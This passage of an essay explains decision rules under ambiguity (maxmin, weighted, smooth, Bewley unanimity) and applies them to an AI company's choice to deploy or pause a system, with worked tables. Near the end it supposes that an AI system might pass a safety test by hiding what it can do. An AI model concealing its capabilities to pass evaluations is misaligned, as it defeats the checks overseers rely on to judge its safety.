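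Ordinary dominance therefore assumes that each option has one probability distribution. Economists call a person probabilistically sophisticated if she has such a distribution for every option, ranks options only by their distributions, and always prefers an option to any it dominates. Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, showed how to derive probabilities from such a person's choices without assuming that she maximises expected utility. Kopylov (2003), in *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, points out that this derivation doesn't work for the urn, and instead derives probabilities for a limited set of events, which here could include drawing a red ball but not drawing a black one.

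The common choices are compatible with unanimous dominance. Black is the better bet if the urn holds 60 black balls and worse if it holds none, so neither bet in the first pair dominates the other under every member of the credal set. The same is true of the second pair.

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, used a coin flip to argue against this pattern. Suppose heads gives you your choice from the first pair and tails gives you your choice from the second. If you make the common choices, you win on heads if the ball is red and on tails if it isn't, so your chance is exactly 50% whatever the colour. Choosing the other bet in each pair would also give you exactly 50%, so your two strict preferences gain you nothing. Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem. It does, because it removes the ambiguity, but the argument still shows that ambiguity-averse people can't assess the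 parts of a gamble separately.

### Rules for choosing without a single probability

Write E_p[u(A)] for the expected utility of option A under one member, p, of the credal set.

- Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989, values A at its lowest expected utility, min E_p[u(A)].
- The weighted rule values A at α × min E_p[u(A)] + (1 − α) × max E_p[u(A)]. The agent is ambiguity-averse if α, the weight on the worst case, is above one half. (Some authors attach α to the best case instead.)
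- The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives each member a weight μ(p) and values A at Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(A)]). If the function φ is concave, a fall in expected utility counts for more than an equal rise, and the agent is ambiguity-averse.
- Truman Bewley's unanimity rule tells an agent to leave the status quo for A only if A has the higher expected utility under every member. Otherwise she stays where she is.

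The first three can produce the common choices. In the table, utility equals dollars. The smooth agent uses the square root for φ and gives equal weight to an urn with no black balls and an urn with 60.

| Rule | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Weighted, α = ¾ | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Smooth | 5.8 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

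Bewley's rule ranks neither pair, so an agent who already holds one of the bets keeps it.

Maxmin takes every distribution in the credal set equally seriously. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje 2023) builds on a more flexible version, which minimises E_p[u(A)] + c(p) over p. The penalty c(p) is larger for less plausible distributions, so the agent worries about them less. Maxmin is the special case where c(p) is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it.

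All four rules in the list respect unanimous dominance if utility rises with the payoff and the credal set includes its endpoints. If A unanimously dominates B, A has the higher expected utility under every member. B does even worse than A under the member that is worst for A, so B's minimum is lower. Likewise, A does even better than B under the member that is best for B, so A's maximum is higher. The weighted rule combines the minimum and maximum, so it also ranks A higher. The smooth model does too, because it averages an increasing function of the expected utilities. Bewley's rule prefers A because its condition is higher expected utility under every member.

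Maxmin agents can all find option A at least as good as option B even without unanimous dominance. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies planners who must divide protection against a disaster such as an earthquake without knowing how the individual losses are related. It proves that, for sets of distributions meeting mild conditions, every maxmin agent with an increasing utility function finds A at least as good as B exactly when each distribution A might have is at least as good, by first-order dominance, as some distribution B might have. This is one of the worst-case comparisons from the discussion of credal sets, and it has the same weakness, because it can compare A under one member of the set with B under another.

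### What a wide background leaves undecided

In the earlier choice, pausing is worth 0 and deploying either gains 1 or loses 10. Suppose the chance of the loss is somewhere between 5% and 20%, and the background follows a Laplace distribution of scale 100. Deploying then dominates if that chance is below 8.6%, and pausing dominates if it is above 9.6%.

At a risk of 20%, everyone who prefers more to less does better by pausing. A maxmin agent values deploying at its worst, which is no better than its value at 20%, while the value of pausing doesn't depend on the risk. So every maxmin agent with an increasing utility function pauses, whether she loves or hates gambling. At a risk of 5%, everyone does better by deploying, so every agent who judges options by their best case deploys. (Both results assume that expected utilities are finite.)

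The weighted rule covers the cases in between. The expected utility of deploying falls linearly as the risk rises, so an agent with weight α on the worst case acts as if the risk were 5% + 15% × α. She deploys if this is below her personal threshold, and the background limits where that threshold can lie.

| Scale of the background | Deploys, whatever her attitude to risk, if α is below | Pauses, whatever her attitude to risk, if α is above |
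|---|---|---|
| No background | Never | Never |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

As the background widens, attitudes to risk stop mattering and the choice depends almost entirely on α. This is because the background spreads out the payoffs under each member of the credal set but provides no evidence about which member is right, and α represents an attitude to uncertainty about which member is right.

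In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) treats attitudes to risk and to ambiguity as independent. In one of her examples, a donor can give $200 to charity A, give it to charity B, or split it equally. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's approach works and 1 if it doesn't. If A has a 55% chance of working and B a 45% chance, the expected value is 3.1 units for giving everything to A and 3 for splitting. A risk-averse donor may still want to split. But Buchak notes, citing Tarsney, that with wide enough background uncertainty, giving everything to the better charity stochastically dominates splitting.

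Now suppose the donor knows that one charity has a 25% chance and the other 75%, but not which is which. Splitting still has an expected value of 3, while giving everything to one charity has an expected value of either 2.5 or 3.5, depending on which she picks. A maxmin donor splits, and a wider background gives her no reason to stop, because splitting dominates giving everything to one charity if that charity has the 25% chance.

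The smooth model is a partial exception. Suppose a risk-neutral agent gives three-quarters of her weight to a 5% risk and a quarter to a 20% risk. Deploying gains 0.0375 on average, so she deploys if she is neutral about ambiguity. With φ(x) = −e^(−kx), she pauses once k exceeds about 0.14, however wide the background is. But she might also be unsure of the background's average value. If her weights on the possible averages follow a Laplace distribution with a scale above about 7, and are independent of her weights on the risk, then she deploys under every increasing φ with a finite average. This is Tarsney's argument applied to expected payoffs instead of payoffs. It can't be applied this way to a maxmin agent, because she assumes the lowest average whichever option she takes.

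Deploying is better at 5% and pausing is better at 20%, so Bewley's agent keeps to the status quo. Under this rule, a company that has not released the system should hold it back, while a company already running the same system, with the same evidence, should keep running it. A tiny first step can change what the rule recommends by changing the status quo. Someone must also decide what the status quo is, and in the middle of a training run it could be either stopping or continuing as planned.

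### When the pause is ambiguous too

So far we have assumed that pausing is worth exactly 0, but this is unrealistic because a pause could backfire in the ways Bostrom lists. Suppose instead that pausing could also lead to a loss of 10, caused by less careful rivals, and otherwise yields 0. The risk from pausing could be as low as zero, but its upper limit is uncertain. The risk from deploying still ranges from 5% to 20%.

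| Highest risk after pausing | Worst expected value of pausing | Worst expected value of deploying | Choice of every maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1.2 | Pause |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1.2 | Pause |
| 15% | −1.5 | −1.2 | Deploy |
| 20% | −2.0 | −1.2 | Deploy |

With the background of scale 100, these choices hold for every increasing utility function. Attitudes to risk matter only if the highest risk after pausing is between about 11.6% and 12.4%. Every row uses the same rule and the same evidence about deploying, but extreme caution favours pausing in two rows and deploying in the other two. Ambiguity aversion implies "when in doubt, pause" only if people know more about the effects of a pause than about the effects of a release.

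The choice also depends on whether the agent is averse to ambiguity or to risk. Buchak compares a programme that certainly does a small amount of good with one that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by an uncertain amount. If the two have equal expected value at the best estimate and the rest of the world contains no ambiguity, an ambiguity-averse donor prefers the certain good. Risk aversion tends to favour preventing the catastrophe, because that insures against the worst outcomes. But if the world is already ambiguous, the ambiguity-averse donor's choice can reverse when one of the programmes offsets that ambiguity.

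Suppose a catastrophe worth −100 has a probability between 1% and 5%. Safety work would halve that probability, and a health programme would certainly add 1.

| | Catastrophe at 1% | Catastrophe at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with neither | −1 | −5 |
| With safety work | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| With the health programme | 0 | −4 |
| Difference safety work makes | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference the health programme makes | 1 | 1 |

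If a maxmin agent cares about how good the world is, she compares −2.5 with −4 and funds the safety work. If she cares about how much good she does herself, she compares 0.5 with 1 and funds the health programme.

### Caution about making a difference

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that caution of the second kind can conflict with benevolence, meaning the desire for the world to be better. Their clearest case involves risk rather than ambiguity. A coin toss decides how good the world will be, and the agent can do nothing, take option A or take option B.

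| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| How good the world is if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| With option A | 20 | 10 |
| With option B | 10 | 20 + x |
| Difference A makes | +10 | +10 |
| Difference B makes | 0 | 20 + x |

For any positive x, B stochastically dominates A. Both give an even chance of 10 and an even chance of something better, and B's better outcome is higher. But A makes a certain difference, while B may make none, so someone who is averse to risk in the difference she makes will choose A when x is small. If her utility is the square root of the difference, she chooses A whenever x is below 20. (Greaves and colleagues put the limit at 2.5, but the square root gives 20.)

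The same problem can arise when the background is independent of the payoffs, rather than linked to them by the coin as in this case. If the risk from deploying is known to be 5%, deploying dominates pausing against the Laplace background of scale 100. Someone who considers only the effect of her own choice, and counts losses twice as heavily as gains, values deploying at 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 and pauses. With a wide background, this kind of risk aversion conflicts with dominance in many ordinary choices.

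An agent can be averse to ambiguity about the difference they make without violating dominance. If the agent has no separate aversion to risk, an option's expected difference under each member of the credal set is its expected value minus the expected value of doing nothing. Under any given member, the amount subtracted is the same for every option, so an option that dominates under every member also makes a larger expected difference under every member. Greaves and colleagues accept this, but show that such agents can still defeat their own cause when they act together.

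One ball will be drawn from each of two urns. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the unknown urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba bets on black, Rochana bets on red, and each chooses an urn. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5. Suppose they put the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn between 40% and 60%. Under the weighted rule, both prefer the known urn if α is above about 0.62. Exactly one of them is then certain to win, which saves 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would also have been certain to win, which would have done as much good as saving 10.5.

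Risk aversion produces the same failure. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each either save two lives while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. Their gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both gamble, they save four lives in total, the same number as if both play safe, but without causing the two small harms. Two funders choosing between AI safety projects built on opposite assumptions could make the mistake of both playing safe.

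Someone might defend such caution as a way to give her life meaning, since a sacrifice that changes nothing can seem wasted. Greaves and colleagues find this motive understandable but doubt that it is coherent in people who seek meaning through benevolence. They leave open whether other moral reasons could support such caution. For instance, a company might have reason to pause if it thinks causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. Stochastic dominance over the value of the world doesn't take that reason into account.

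St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is more sympathetic to this kind of caution but objects to measuring every option against doing nothing. Suppose a tornado will strike in one of two equally likely states if an agent does nothing, and in the other state if she acts. Acting leaves the chance of a tornado unchanged, but it might cause one. If she is averse to risk in the difference she makes, she therefore prefers to do nothing. Almost any action has side effects of this sort, so she will tend towards inaction.

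St Jules suggests sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. Acting and doing nothing then rank equally in the tornado case, and a stochastically dominant option always ranks higher. But this change makes the agent sensitive again to the welfare of beings she can't affect, and it gives up the idea that the difference she makes is whatever changes in the actual state of the world. St Jules notes that people who hold that idea could reject stochastic dominance and keep only statewise dominance, which the original view already satisfies.

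### Plans that don't survive new information

Ambiguity aversion also causes problems over time. Suppose a company knows that the risk from deploying is 5%, and can run a free safety test that half of all such systems pass. Nobody knows whether passing is a good sign, because a system might pass by being safe or by hiding what it can do. The dangerous systems could all be among those that pass or all among those that fail, so after either result the risk is somewhere between 0% and 10%.

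Before the test, deploying has an expected value of 0.45, so a maxmin company deploys. After either a pass or a fail, deploying has a worst-case risk of 10% and an expected value of −0.1 at that risk, so the company pauses. With the background of scale 100, a maxmin company makes these choices under every increasing utility function, because deploying dominates at a 5% risk and pausing dominates at 10%. Under the weighted rule, a risk-neutral company makes the same choices if α is above about 0.91.

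A company that foresees this has a reason to avoid the test, and would give up as much as 0.45 to do so. If it gives up 0.1, it ends up 0.1 worse off in every possible state than if it had run the test, ignored the result and deployed. Unanimous dominance, applied to complete plans, forbids this. So a rule that respects dominance in each separate choice can still lead to a dominated sequence of choices. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raised objections of this kind against the whole literature on ambiguity aversion.

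The company could adopt the best plan at the start and stick to it. Elga found this approach, known as resolute choice, no more plausible than a superstition. Here it would mean deploying a system that the company's own rule, applied to its current evidence, requires holding back.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a different solution in 2003, which restricts the credal set so that judgements before and after the news always agree. To satisfy the restriction here, the company would have to allow that the risk might be 10% among the systems that pass and, at the same time, 10% among those that fail. Its credal set would then include an overall risk of 10%, and it would pause from the start. Its choices would be consistent, but only because it had treated a risk it knew to be 5% as if it might be 10%.
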